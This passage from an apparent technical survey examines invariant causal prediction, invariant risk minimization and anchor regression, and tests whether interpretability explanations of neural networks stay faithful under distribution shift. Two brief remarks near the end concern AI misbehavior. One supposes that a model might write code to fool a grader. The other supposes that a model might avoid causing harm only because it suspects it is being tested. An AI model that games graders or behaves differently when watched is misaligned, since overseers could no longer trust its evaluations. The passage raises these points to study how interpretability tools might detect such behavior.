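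In the chain, environments a and b violate descendant activation, since $\{X_1, X_2\}$ passes. Environments a and c violate parent activation, since the empty set passes. If parent activation holds, every passing set contains all the direct causes, and the set of direct causes passes too. The intersection of the passing sets, which ICP reports, is then exactly the set of direct causes, even if some passing sets include descendants. If parent activation fails, ICP may miss direct causes. When Patel broke this condition in simulations, the average overlap between reported and true causes fell from 0.41 to 0.03 (where 1 is a perfect match), mostly because ICP reported almost no variables.

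These conditions specify when a collection of environments is varied enough, but researchers can't fully check them from data. Both require that changes don't cancel out, and parent activation can fail in ordinary systems. For instance, if $Y$ levels off once one of its causes is large, an environment that makes that cause large will hide the effects of changes in the others.

### Testing invariance on finite data

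The guarantee also assumes a test that rejects truly invariant sets no more often than intended, and such tests are hard to build. Patel measured how often several designs rejected the set of true causes in simulated data, when the intended rate was 0.05. The first design, which fitted one regression to all the environments together and compared data points with similar predicted values, had an error rate of 0.493 on linear data. An established test, the generalised covariance measure, had an error rate of 1.000.

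These errors arise because a strong intervention moves an environment's data into a region where few points from other environments lie. A test that doesn't compare points with closely matching predictors can wrongly report this separation as a change in the relationship. The generalised covariance measure also needs an estimate of the probability that each point belongs to each environment given its predictors, and strong interventions push these probabilities close to 0 or 1. Large differences between environments therefore make invariance more informative but harder to test. If two environments don't overlap at all, the data can't show whether the relationship is the same in both.

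Patel's preferred test groups data points by their predictors and then shuffles the environment labels within each group. Its error rates were 0.067, 0.060 and 0.087 for three kinds of mechanism, which is much better but still a little high. The test also had low power, rejecting sets that combined the true causes with a descendant only 28% of the time. In an experiment with 1,000 candidate predictors and a sample size of 1,000, reporting the intersection produced an average of 0.38 false causes per run. The test sometimes rejected the true set, and the intersection could then include variables outside it, so this result is consistent with the theorem of Peters and colleagues.

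### The cost of searching

With $p$ predictors, ICP may have to test all $2^p$ subsets, which is more than 33 million when $p = 25$. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that methods that search all subsets took over half an hour at that size. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues reduced the search by first picking ten candidate genes for each target and then testing sets of at most three. Such screening is safe only if it doesn't discard a true cause.

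Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, proved that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, not just in existing algorithms. They consider linear regression in two environments where all the variances and covariances are known exactly, so there is no sampling noise. They show that deciding whether any non-empty set of predictors has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. The problem stays NP-hard even when the environments contain enough information to identify the true set. They also show that, if no such algorithm exists, no fast method can guarantee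 reasonably accurate coefficients in every case.

The search is what makes the problem hard, since checking a single proposed set takes only a few matrix calculations. Likewise, checking one explanation may take little computation even when listing every rival that would pass the same test takes a lot.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and extra structure can make the search much easier. Wang and colleagues assume that environments differ only in shifts or noise added to the predictors. They prove that, under further conditions, an ordinary gradient method, which improves a solution in small steps, converges to the causal model. Two environments can be enough, however many predictors there are.

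Madaleno and colleagues avoid searching over subsets by fitting one model with separate coefficients for each environment, then checking which coefficients are nonzero and nearly equal across environments. The chain example shows why this shortcut needs care if the candidates may include effects of $Y$. In environments a and b, the coefficient on $X_2$ is 1/2, so $X_2$ would pass even though it is an effect of $Y$. When environment c is added, the coefficient on $X_1$ also changes, so $X_1$ would fail even though it is the true cause.

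### Invariant risk minimization

ICP needs a list of meaningful variables to choose from. An image comes as pixels, and it makes little sense to ask which pixels cause the label "cow". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed a method, usually shortened to IRM, that learns its own variables. It looks for features $\Phi$ of the input and a predictor $w$ that uses them, such that $w$ is the best possible predictor from those features in every training environment at once:

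$$\min_{\Phi, w} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{v} R^e(v \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of environments and $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. If a feature's relation to the label varies, the best predictor using it would differ between environments, so the constraint should exclude that feature. Because the exact problem is hard to solve, the practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty that grows with how much a small change to $w$ would reduce the loss in some environment.

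IRM and ICP can disagree even on the three-variable chain. Suppose IRM uses squared error and linear features. With environments a and b, it would choose the predictor $(X_1 + X_2)/2$, which satisfies the constraint and has half the error of $X_1$. With a and c, it would choose $X_1$, while ICP reports nothing. That choice happens to be correct, but IRM would make the same choice if the data came from the model in which $Y$ has no causes, because its objective rewards accuracy among stable predictors whether or not their features cause $Y$.

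*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that this problem is general. In the paper's model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while other, "environmental" features have a relation to it that varies across environments. In the linear case, IRM is guaranteed to recover the right predictor only if there are more environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, some predictor that uses environmental features typically satisfies IRM's constraint and has lower loss than the right predictor, so IRM selects it. For complex data such as images, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far more environmental features than environments.

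Their nonlinear result is worse. They construct a predictor that matches the correct one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data and incurs almost no penalty. In a new environment far enough from the training environments, the constructed predictor behaves almost exactly like one from ordinary training. If the correlations between environmental features and labels reverse there, its accuracy can be close to zero. The number of training samples needed to distinguish it from the correct predictor grows exponentially with the number of environmental features.

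The original paper on invariant risk minimization reports some of these limits. Its guarantee for the linear case requires more environments as the number of parameters in the learned features grows, and it has no guarantee for the nonlinear case, though two environments were often enough in its experiments. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version can miss natural invariances even on very simple problems modeled on the method's own motivating examples. It can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. It is also extremely sensitive to which samples are in the data.

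### When the causal predictor is not the best one

Even a perfect method for finding causes would not always give the best predictions. Gu and colleagues use the example of telling cows from camels when 95% of the animals stand on their usual background in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant predictor ignores the background because its relation to the label varies between environments. Ignoring it makes sense if the background might become misleading, but discards useful information in any new environment where most cows still stand on grass.

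The same is true of the chain. The predictor $(X_1 + X_2)/2$ has an average squared error of $(1+t)/4$, compared with 1 for $X_1$, so it is more accurate whenever $t$ is below 3, even though it uses an effect of $Y$. The two predictors tie in environment c.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, analyze this trade-off for linear models. In their main example, $A$ marks the environment and is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $H$ is a hidden cause of both $X$ and $Y$:

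$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of $X$ is 1. Ordinary least squares gives about 1.67, because a high $X$ suggests a high $H$, which raises $Y$ further. Now suppose that new data replace $A$ with a fixed shift $v$. The average squared error of predicting $Y$ by $bX$ is then

$$1 + (3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2(1 + v^2).$$

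Anchor regression gives a coefficient between these two. It multiplies the part of the prediction error that $A$ explains by a number $\gamma$, adds the rest of the error, and minimizes the total. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives least squares, and in this example the result approaches the causal coefficient as $\gamma$ grows. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the coefficient for each $\gamma$ minimizes the worst-case error over shifts of a limited size, here $v^2 \le \gamma$. The table shows the errors calculated from the formula.

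| Coefficient | No shift | $v = 1.8$ | $v = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, $b = 1$ | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Least squares, $b \approx 1.67$ | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$, $b \approx 1.29$ | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |

Least squares has lower error than the causal coefficient for every shift smaller than 2, twice the size of the shifts in the training data. The causal coefficient has the highest error in the first two columns and stands out only because its error is constant. It is the best choice only if someone wants protection against shifts of any size. By the same logic, a tester who ranks explanations by agreement after a modest shift may prefer one that names the wrong variables.

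That constancy depends on what shifts. In another example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shift the hidden cause $H$ instead of $X$. The causal coefficient then does worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift, because $H$ affects $Y$ directly and the causal coefficient doesn't use the information about $H$ contained in $X$.

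## Applying invariance to explanations of a trained model

When a tester runs ICP on a trained model, the outcome is the model's output, the candidate predictors are the features named in an explanation, and the environments are several sets of inputs. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, and ICP returns the features common to every subset that passes. To test a single explanation, the tester can skip the search over subsets and check only the full set of named features.

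### What changes when the weights are frozen

A frozen network computes its output only from its input, so any given input produces the same output (or the same probabilities, if the network samples its output) in every environment. The full input is therefore always an invariant set. This explanation is trivial, but the network's dependence on its input alone makes ICP's requirement that the environments not act directly on the outcome much easier to meet. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, used continents as environments in a study of fertility rates, so they had to assume that a continent affects fertility only through the variables they measured. With a frozen network, a change in the mix of inputs can affect the output only through the input. The tester must still avoid choosing inputs by looking at the outputs, for instance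 by collecting prompts that the model refused.

Input features also come before the output, so they can't be effects of it. This avoids the problem in the chain example, where a stable and accurate predictor was an effect of $Y$. The problem returns if the candidates include something the model produces after its answer, such as a written justification.

Omitted features are a bigger problem. Most explanations name only a few features, and any others that the model uses act as hidden causes. An omitted feature does no harm if it is independent of the named ones and equally common in every environment, because it only adds noise. If its frequency changes, the output's distribution given the named features usually changes too. Peters and colleagues warn that an incomplete set of direct causes may not be invariant, and Heinze-Deml and colleagues note that ICP then tends to return nothing. A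 frozen model's output has the same distribution given the full input in every environment. So if every subset of the named features fails the invariance test, the explanation has omitted something that affects the output, unless the test made an error or the tester selected inputs by their outputs.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* proves a limit on the harm such omissions can do in learned dictionaries of features. The loss of faithfulness, as the paper measures it, is at most a constant times the change in the activations' second moments (the averages of their squares and pairwise products). In the language models GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, shifts over time changed these moments less than changes of domain or adversarial inputs did, and caused smaller losses.

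### ICP on the toy model

The toy model from earlier outputs $A \text{ XOR } C$, but it computes this by comparing A with B to get $h$ and then comparing $h$ with B and C. Suppose the candidates are A and B. C is an omitted feature that equals 1 in 1% of cases in every environment. The table gives the probability that the output is 1 in three environments. In the last, B still matches A 95% of the time.

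| Given | Audit data | B independent of A | A equals 1 in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 79.4% |
| A = 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| A = 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| B = 1 | 94.1% | 50% | 97.7% |
| B = 0 | 5.9% | 50% | 18.0% |

B makes no difference to the output once A is known, so $\{A, B\}$ passes whenever $\{A\}$ does. If the environments are the audit data and the data where B is independent of A, the empty set also passes, because A is a fair coin in both and the output therefore equals 1 half the time. ICP then reports nothing. If we add the environment where A equals 1 in 80% of cases, the empty set fails and ICP reports $\{A\}$.

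The new environment also shows that an invariance test can be more sensitive than a comparison of agreement. E1, the explanation that the model outputs B, agrees with the model 94.1% of the time there, the same as on the audit data. But its error rate, which was 5.9% for both values of B on the audit data, is now 18.0% when B is 0 and 2.3% when B is 1. An invariance test detects this change because it checks each value of B separately.

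ICP's answer, $\{A\}$, correctly identifies which candidate the output depends on. But it does not show how the network computes the output, because ICP would also return $\{A\}$ for a network that never read B. This is an example of the limit that *SIFT* proves for tests that use only a model's responses.

Recording $h$ and adding it to the candidates doesn't help. $\{A\}$ still passes, but so does $\{h, B\}$, because $h$ and B together determine A. The two sets share no variables, so the report is empty again. E2 and E3 use these same sets to predict the output, so this is the same tie between those two explanations, and breaking it still requires an intervention inside the model. If the tester added an environment with $h$ set to 0, ICP would report $\{h, B\}$.

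Heinze-Deml and colleagues found a similar tie in their fertility data, where infant mortality and under-five mortality are so closely correlated that either can replace the other. Three sets of predictors passed, but no predictor was in all three. Heinze-Deml and colleagues suggest reporting "defining sets", which are minimal groups that contain at least one member of every passing set. The two mortality rates form such a group, so at least one of them is probably a cause, although the data can't show which. With $h$ among the candidates, the toy model's defining sets are $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, h\}$. Defining sets suit explanations of language and image models, whose inputs contain many near-duplicate features.

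ICP can also wrongly report a feature if the list of candidates omits the one the network uses, so its guarantee for explanations depends on that list. Suppose B is the only candidate, and the tester compares the audit data with an environment where B equals 1 in 80% of cases and A matches B 95% of the time whichever value B takes. The output's distribution given B is the same in both, but its overall distribution changes, so ICP reports B. B may well influence the output through A in the process that generates the inputs, but it has no effect on the output within the network.

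With inputs as simple as A, B and C, a tester could flip B and see whether the output changes. ICP is more useful when nobody can change one feature alone. For example, it is hard to remove lung opacity from a real X-ray without changing anything else. The tester then needs a statistical test that works for nonlinear relationships, and no useful test of this kind is valid without further assumptions. Heinze-Deml and colleagues found that fitting one nonlinear model to all the environments together and comparing its errors across them is fairly robust. But every test they tried did poorly at identifying the causes when there were more than two, and a language model's answer may easily depend on more than two features of a prompt.

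### Surrogates trained against worst-case shifts

Other researchers build stability into the method that produces the explanation. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, begin with a case much like E1, in which an explanation names the wrong one of two perfectly correlated inputs. Their method, ROPE, fits a simple surrogate, such as a linear model or a set of if-then rules, by minimizing its worst loss over a range of shifts:

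$$\hat E = \arg\min_{E} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_\delta}\left[\ell(E(x), f(x))\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for disagreeing with the model $f$, and $P_\delta$ is the original distribution with every input shifted by the same vector $\delta$. The set $\Delta$ limits how far each feature can move and how far all of them can move in total. This shift leaves the correlations between features intact, so the objective would only partly address the problem that motivates the method. The objective is also hard to compute, so ROPE instead minimizes an upper bound on it. The bound uses the worst shift for each input separately, which can break correlations.

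ROPE is designed for predictive stability, but a small worst-case error also has implications for faithfulness. If the average worst-case error is at most $\varepsilon$, moving one feature by a permitted amount changes the surrogate's output and the model's output by amounts that differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average. A surrogate with a small $\varepsilon$ must therefore respond to each feature roughly as the model does, at least for changes of that size. This would rule out E1, but it doesn't constrain internal steps, so E2 would do as well as E3.

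Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on bail records from two states, school records from two districts and health records from two counties. They built explanations of a five-layer neural network on data from one group and measured how often the explanations agreed with the network on the other. ROPE's agreement fell by 0% to 7% of its original value. The drop was 12% to 19% for LIME and SHAP, two common methods that explain individual predictions, and 21% to 23% for MUSE, a rule-based method. An explanation can keep most of its agreement and still match the network poorly. On the school records, the agreement of a single ROPE linear model did not fall, but it was only 57% on both groups. A ROPE version with separate rule sets for different subgroups went from 73% to 71%.

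They also tested faithfulness more directly by explaining models whose structure they already knew. They trained a logistic regression on one group's bail records, built explanations of it using the other group's records, and measured the distance between each explanation's coefficients and the model's. The distance was 2.69 for ROPE, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME, so robust training brought the surrogate closer to the model's real structure but did not fully recover it. However, the surrogate in this test had the same form as the model, whereas a deep network has no short list of coefficients to recover.

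### Locally invariant explanations

LIME explains a single prediction by generating altered copies of the input, recording the model's outputs on them and fitting a linear model. A new random batch of copies can give quite different coefficients. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) tries to fix this with LINEX, a method inspired by invariant risk minimization. LINEX resamples one batch of copies to make two environments and adjusts a linear model for each in turn until the two settle on a joint set of coefficients. Under assumptions that include independent features, a feature's final coefficient is zero if its best coefficients in the two environments have opposite signs, and the smaller of the two in size if they have the same sign.

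On a small dataset of iris flowers, the average difference between the coefficients for neighboring examples was 0.319 with LIME and 0.044 with LINEX. The two methods had about the same error in reproducing the model's outputs (0.015 and 0.013). On images of clothing, LINEX was more consistent than a LIME variant that generates realistic copies, but its error was higher, at 0.100 compared with 0.001.

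LINEX provides re-derivation stability, mainly against sampling noise, because both environments come from the same batch. This stability doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, and the rule can even delete an input that the model uses. In the toy model, changing A from 0 to 1 raises the output when C is 0 and lowers it when C is 1. If C were usually 0 in one environment and usually 1 in the other, A would get a coefficient of zero, even though it affects the output on every input. Dhurandhar and colleagues want the rule to be this cautious because they expect explanations to be used for advice, and a lender shouldn't tell one applicant to raise their salary and a nearly identical applicant to lower it.

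They also want two models that behave identically on all inputs to receive the same explanation. That is reasonable for advice, but it means the method can't describe a model's internal steps. Experts found that LINEX's attributions for a financial institution's fraud detector made sense in 913 of 1,000 cases, which is evidence that the attributions are plausible but not that they are faithful.

A change in a re-derived explanation is equally hard to interpret. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) shows that Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input features, can change when only the correlation between inputs changes and the model stays fixed. Take a model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose both equal 1. If the inputs are independent, $x_1$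 gets all the credit. If their correlation is 0.8, the paper's definition gives $x_1$ a value of 0.6 and $x_2$ a value of 0.4. The paper sensibly uses such changes to monitor how new data interact with a deployed model. But the change in this example doesn't mean that the original explanation was wrong. The new one is worse, because it credits an input that the model ignores.

### Guarantees for neuron labels

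Yan and colleagues prove guarantees for methods that label a neuron by choosing, from a finite list of concepts, the one that best matches its activity on a sample of images. One way to measure the match is the share of images on which the concept is present exactly when the neuron is active. For this measure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample figure for every concept on the list is within

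$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, where $|C|$ is the number of concepts and $n$ the number of images. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 2.3 percentage points. The chosen label's true match is then at most 4.6 points below that of the best concept on the list.

They call this a guarantee of faithfulness, but it covers only sampling error. The theorem assumes that the images are independent draws from the distribution to which the guarantee applies, so it does not establish predictive stability under shift. In their X-ray example, two labels match the neuron equally well, and the guarantee applies equally to the wrong label and the right one.

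Yan and colleagues also analyze re-derivation stability. They resample the images 100 times, rerun the labeling method on each sample, and collect the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 of the runs. They give a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the desired concept, provided the concept is on the list and matches the neuron better than every other concept on it by some fixed margin. In the X-ray example the margin is zero, so the guarantee does not apply where a tester most needs to tell a faithful label from a spurious one. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all resample the same images.

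The experiments suggest that more stable labels are not always better. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the method NetDissect gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, but CLIP-Dissect sometimes captured concepts that NetDissect missed.

### Certified Circuits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee for circuits. For each of 100 image classes, they start with 50 images and make 1,000 random subsets, deleting each image with probability 0.6. They run an existing circuit search on every subset. A component enters the certified circuit if the searches select it more than 95% of the time, with an allowance for sampling error. The method certifies a component as outside the circuit if the searches omit it equally consistently. It abstains on the remaining components, which are also left out of the circuit.

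The theorem states that, with 99.9% confidence, these certified decisions would be the same for any dataset within $r$ edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With a deletion probability $p$ and a threshold $\tau$,

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor.$$

For the image experiments, $r = 1$, so the guarantee covers a change to one image out of 50, whereas a distribution shift would typically change most of them. For tasks with GPT-2 Small, $r$ reached 59 with 100 prompts, but this required a deletion probability of 0.99, which left an average of one prompt in each subset.

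This is re-derivation stability, which protects against accidents of sampling but not against a correlation that runs through the whole dataset. If every crocodile photograph showed a riverbank, the search could select a component that responded to riverbanks on nearly every subset of the data, and that component could be certified. This result would be right if the network used riverbanks to recognize crocodiles and wrong if the search had merely picked up a correlation, but the certificate would be the same in either case.

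The experiments on shifted images measure how accurately circuits classify the images, not predictive stability. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because standard classifiers get them wrong, certified circuits from the network ResNet-101 classified 94% of images correctly, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network. The certified circuits and the network must therefore disagree on at least 87% of the images, so the circuits predict the network's behavior very poorly here. *Faithful to What?* found a milder mismatch of the same kind in its housing data, where a linear surrogate trained only to imitate a network had lower error than the network on the highest-income tenth of homes.

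The scores may not even show that the circuits recognize the right objects. Anani and colleagues test each class's circuit only on images from that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get a perfect score on crocodiles. Certified circuits also scored 98% on ImageNet-O, whose images belong to categories the network cannot output. This suggests that removing the rest of the network may bias the output toward the circuit's class.

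Robustness and faithfulness conflict more deeply in what the method discards. For the class "digital watch", the components on which it abstained responded mostly to hands, wrists and other accompanying details, and dropping those components raised accuracy by 26%. Anani and colleagues count this as removing spurious cues. But if the network relies on wrists to recognize watches, a faithful explanation has to include them, and an explanation that omits them describes a better classifier than the one under study.

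The language experiments give better evidence of predictive stability, because the full model often answers correctly there too. In one task, GPT-2 has to continue a phrase such as "from the year 1799 to the year" with a later year. When Anani and colleagues inserted distracting text before the answer, the full model and a certified circuit with 0.8% of its connections both answered every test prompt correctly. An ordinary circuit did too, but needed 4% of the connections. This supports the claim that the small circuit is enough to produce the behavior under that shift, but leaves open whether the full model normally relies on this circuit alone.

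## Whether faithful explanations stay accurate under shift

According to premise 1, a faithful explanation keeps its agreement with the model when the input distribution shifts. A direct test would need explanations that researchers already know to be faithful, and few, if any, exist for large networks. The closest substitutes are explanations of how a model solves a small, artificial task, whose main steps researchers have checked by intervening inside the model. Even these explanations often lose accuracy when the prompts change. Many of them may still be right about the original prompts, so it matters whether anyone can tell in advance where an explanation applies.

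### Predicting when a model will answer correctly

If researchers know the mechanism a model uses to solve a task, they could check whether the model is using it on an unfamiliar prompt and so predict whether the answer will be right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried this on five tasks, mainly with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two tasks involve manipulating symbols, either to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" or to judge whether a price lies between two limits (PriceTag). Two involve recalling knowledge (RAVEL and the exam benchmark MMLU), and one tests instruction-following (UnlearnHP). For each task they made two changes to the prompts, such as adding typos, switching the currency symbol or using names from another language.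 They picked changes that leave the task the same but make the model less accurate.

Their most successful method is called counterfactual simulation. On the sentence-completion task, it works like this:

1. Start with an explanation that earlier researchers tested by intervention. Here, the model works out whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence, then outputs the name in that position.
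2. Find where the network stores the position. A search looks for directions in the hidden activations such that copying the activity along them from one prompt to another changes the answer as the explanation predicts.
3. Run the model on the new prompt and record its activity along those directions.
4. Copy that activity into the model's runs on several familiar prompts. If the answer to the new prompt is the first name, the model should now give the first name in each familiar prompt, even where the right answer is the second.
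5. Average the results. If the copied activity reliably has the expected effect, predict that the model will answer the new prompt correctly.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with ordinary probes, which are trained to predict correctness from activations that may play no causal role. Each score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a correctly answered prompt above a wrongly answered one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The confidence and probe columns show the best version of each.

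| Change to the prompts | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names from another language (sentence completion) | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Different currency (PriceTag) | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Different worked examples (RAVEL) | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Distracting text (MMLU) | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes. Its advantage was small on MMLU, and on the unchanged MMLU questions confidence did slightly better (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues say this is probably because MMLU mixes subjects as different as abstract algebra and international law. The questions share only their multiple-choice format, so the explanation covers very little of how the model answers them.

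Predicting correctness is a different task from testing an explanation. Confidence scores predict correctness fairly well without explaining anything, and a faithful description of a step can be useless for predicting it. For example, some early-layer activations had strong causal effects on the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

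For the two symbolic tasks, though, we can test premise 1 directly with the same data. The explanations of these tasks always predict the correct answer, so their agreement with the model equals the model's accuracy. On sentence completion, accuracy fell from 98% to 83% with foreign names and to 71% with rephrased sentences. On PriceTag, it fell from 96% to 91% with a different currency and to 80% with typos. Two of the best-tested explanations in the field therefore lost agreement under shifts that left the task unchanged. Huang and colleagues selected shifts that caused drops, so these drops are larger than randomly chosen shifts would give. They also found that a check inside the model could identify many of the prompts on which the explanation failed.

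### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked whether tools that read a model's activations help predict how its behavior will change when someone edits the prompt. Their automated system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of many prompts, and a second model flags any unexpected behavior. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each flagged behavior, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behavior still occurs. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameter names misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

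A language model wrote these explanations, so Karvonen and colleagues don't assume they are true and use only the measured results of the edits. In the main test, a predictor (usually Claude Opus 4.8) reads the original transcript and estimates the probability that an edit would change the behavior. Some predictors could also make five queries about the model's activations, using a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). Predictors with these tools did no better than predictors that read only the transcript. This result held for two target models, three families of predictor and many settings.

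The tools helped in some cases. On the coding error, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as generating a random integer between "min" and "max", which pointed to the misleading names. But other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, and these cases canceled out the gains. The outputs almost always mentioned both the prompt feature and the behavior in question, but they almost never indicated whether the feature caused the behavior.

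This limits what we can conclude from the result about premise 1. A description can be true of a model's internal state and still make no prediction about an edited prompt, which leaves no agreement between prediction and behavior to measure. The descriptions may also have been accurate but redundant, because a capable reader could get the same information from the transcript. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, started with explanations that specify how an internal variable affects the answer, which may be part of why their method worked and these tools did not.

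Karvonen and colleagues call their test a proxy for how Anthropic uses such tools. In the test, anyone who can sample from the model can check what an edit does by trying it, whereas Anthropic mostly uses the tools where nobody can check the answer. Most of the tested behaviors were also simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. More sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be easier to read from activations. Anthropic's reports often concern what a model believed, rather than what it would have done otherwise. The researchers still find the failure on simple behaviors discouraging and recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

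A commentary in the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* adds that the test favors methods that look only at inputs and outputs, because every correct answer comes from editing a prompt. The commentary's author expects tools that examine a model's internals to be most useful where the right edit is hard to make. For example, a model might avoid causing harm only because it suspects it is being tested, and researchers may be unable to build a scenario realistic enough to remove that suspicion.

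The study also shows that predictions about changed inputs can improve without any account of internal steps. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the outcomes of CHIVE's edits. Both became much better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although the training data contained no such hints.

### When the model changes how it solves the task

A network has fixed weights, but it can process different prompts in different ways, so an explanation of one way it solves a task may fail on prompts it handles differently.

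Sentence completion is the best-known example. Earlier researchers found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small and summarized it as a three-step algorithm: find all the names so far, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding three words can make this algorithm fail. If "Mary was happy" comes right after the mention of the store in the example above, both names appear twice, so the algorithm discards both and has nothing to output. GPT-2 Small still ranks "Mary" above "John" with about 89% confidence.

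The original circuit preferred "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. The table shows the average difference between the log probabilities of the right and wrong names.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit found on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Right name appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Right name appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

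The original circuit scores high because researchers test circuits by overwriting everything outside them with average activity. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. In this test, the heads that detect repeated names kept only their connection from the second "John", so they could not detect the second "Mary", and the circuit always rejected "John". In the full model, several of these heads attend about equally to both repeats.

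When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found all 26 of the original components and all 110 of the original connections, plus 10 new connections for each extra mention of the right name. The list of components was therefore almost unchanged, but the three-step description no longer held, and the original circuit no longer matched the model's behavior. Whether the explanation stayed accurate depends on whether it was meant to list the components, describe the steps, or reproduce the model's behavior.

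Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for the same problem on a larger scale. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of label, and found a separate circuit for each variant in up to three models. They then took 136 pairs of variants that differ in one respect and ran each circuit on the other variant's prompts. Let $f(C_i, D_j)$ be the score of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$'s prompts, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than disabling the whole circuit. The transfer from $i$ to $j$ fails if

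$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) > \max(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a noise floor. To set it, they resampled a variant's 200 test prompts twice, compared its own circuit's scores on the two samples, and repeated this 2,000 times. Only 5% of these comparisons gave a difference larger than the floor, which was typically about 5.6 percentage points.

Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The 86 one-way failures are hard to interpret because the rule compares a transferred circuit's score with that of the circuit found on the new prompts, not with its own score on the original prompts. In some of these failures, the circuit's score does drop. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one task lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. A circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.80 on those questions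 and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But a circuit found on lists of three objects scored 0.41 on its own prompts and 0.44 on lists of eight, and still counts as a failure because the circuit found on lists of eight scored 1.06 there.

Failure in both directions is better evidence that the model uses different mechanisms. The table gives the shortfall in percentage points for these seven pairs.

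| Model | Variants | First to second | Second to first | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Names, letter labels | 27.0 | 12.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names, letter labels | 14.2 | 10.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Names, letter labels | 7.8 | 26.9 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Third person, extra sentence | 6.4 | 24.2 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Third object, eighth object | 53.8 | 12.1 | 5.8 |
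| Qwen2.5-7B | Fourth object, eighth object | 30.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First object, eighth object | 39.0 | 18.1 | 12.2 |

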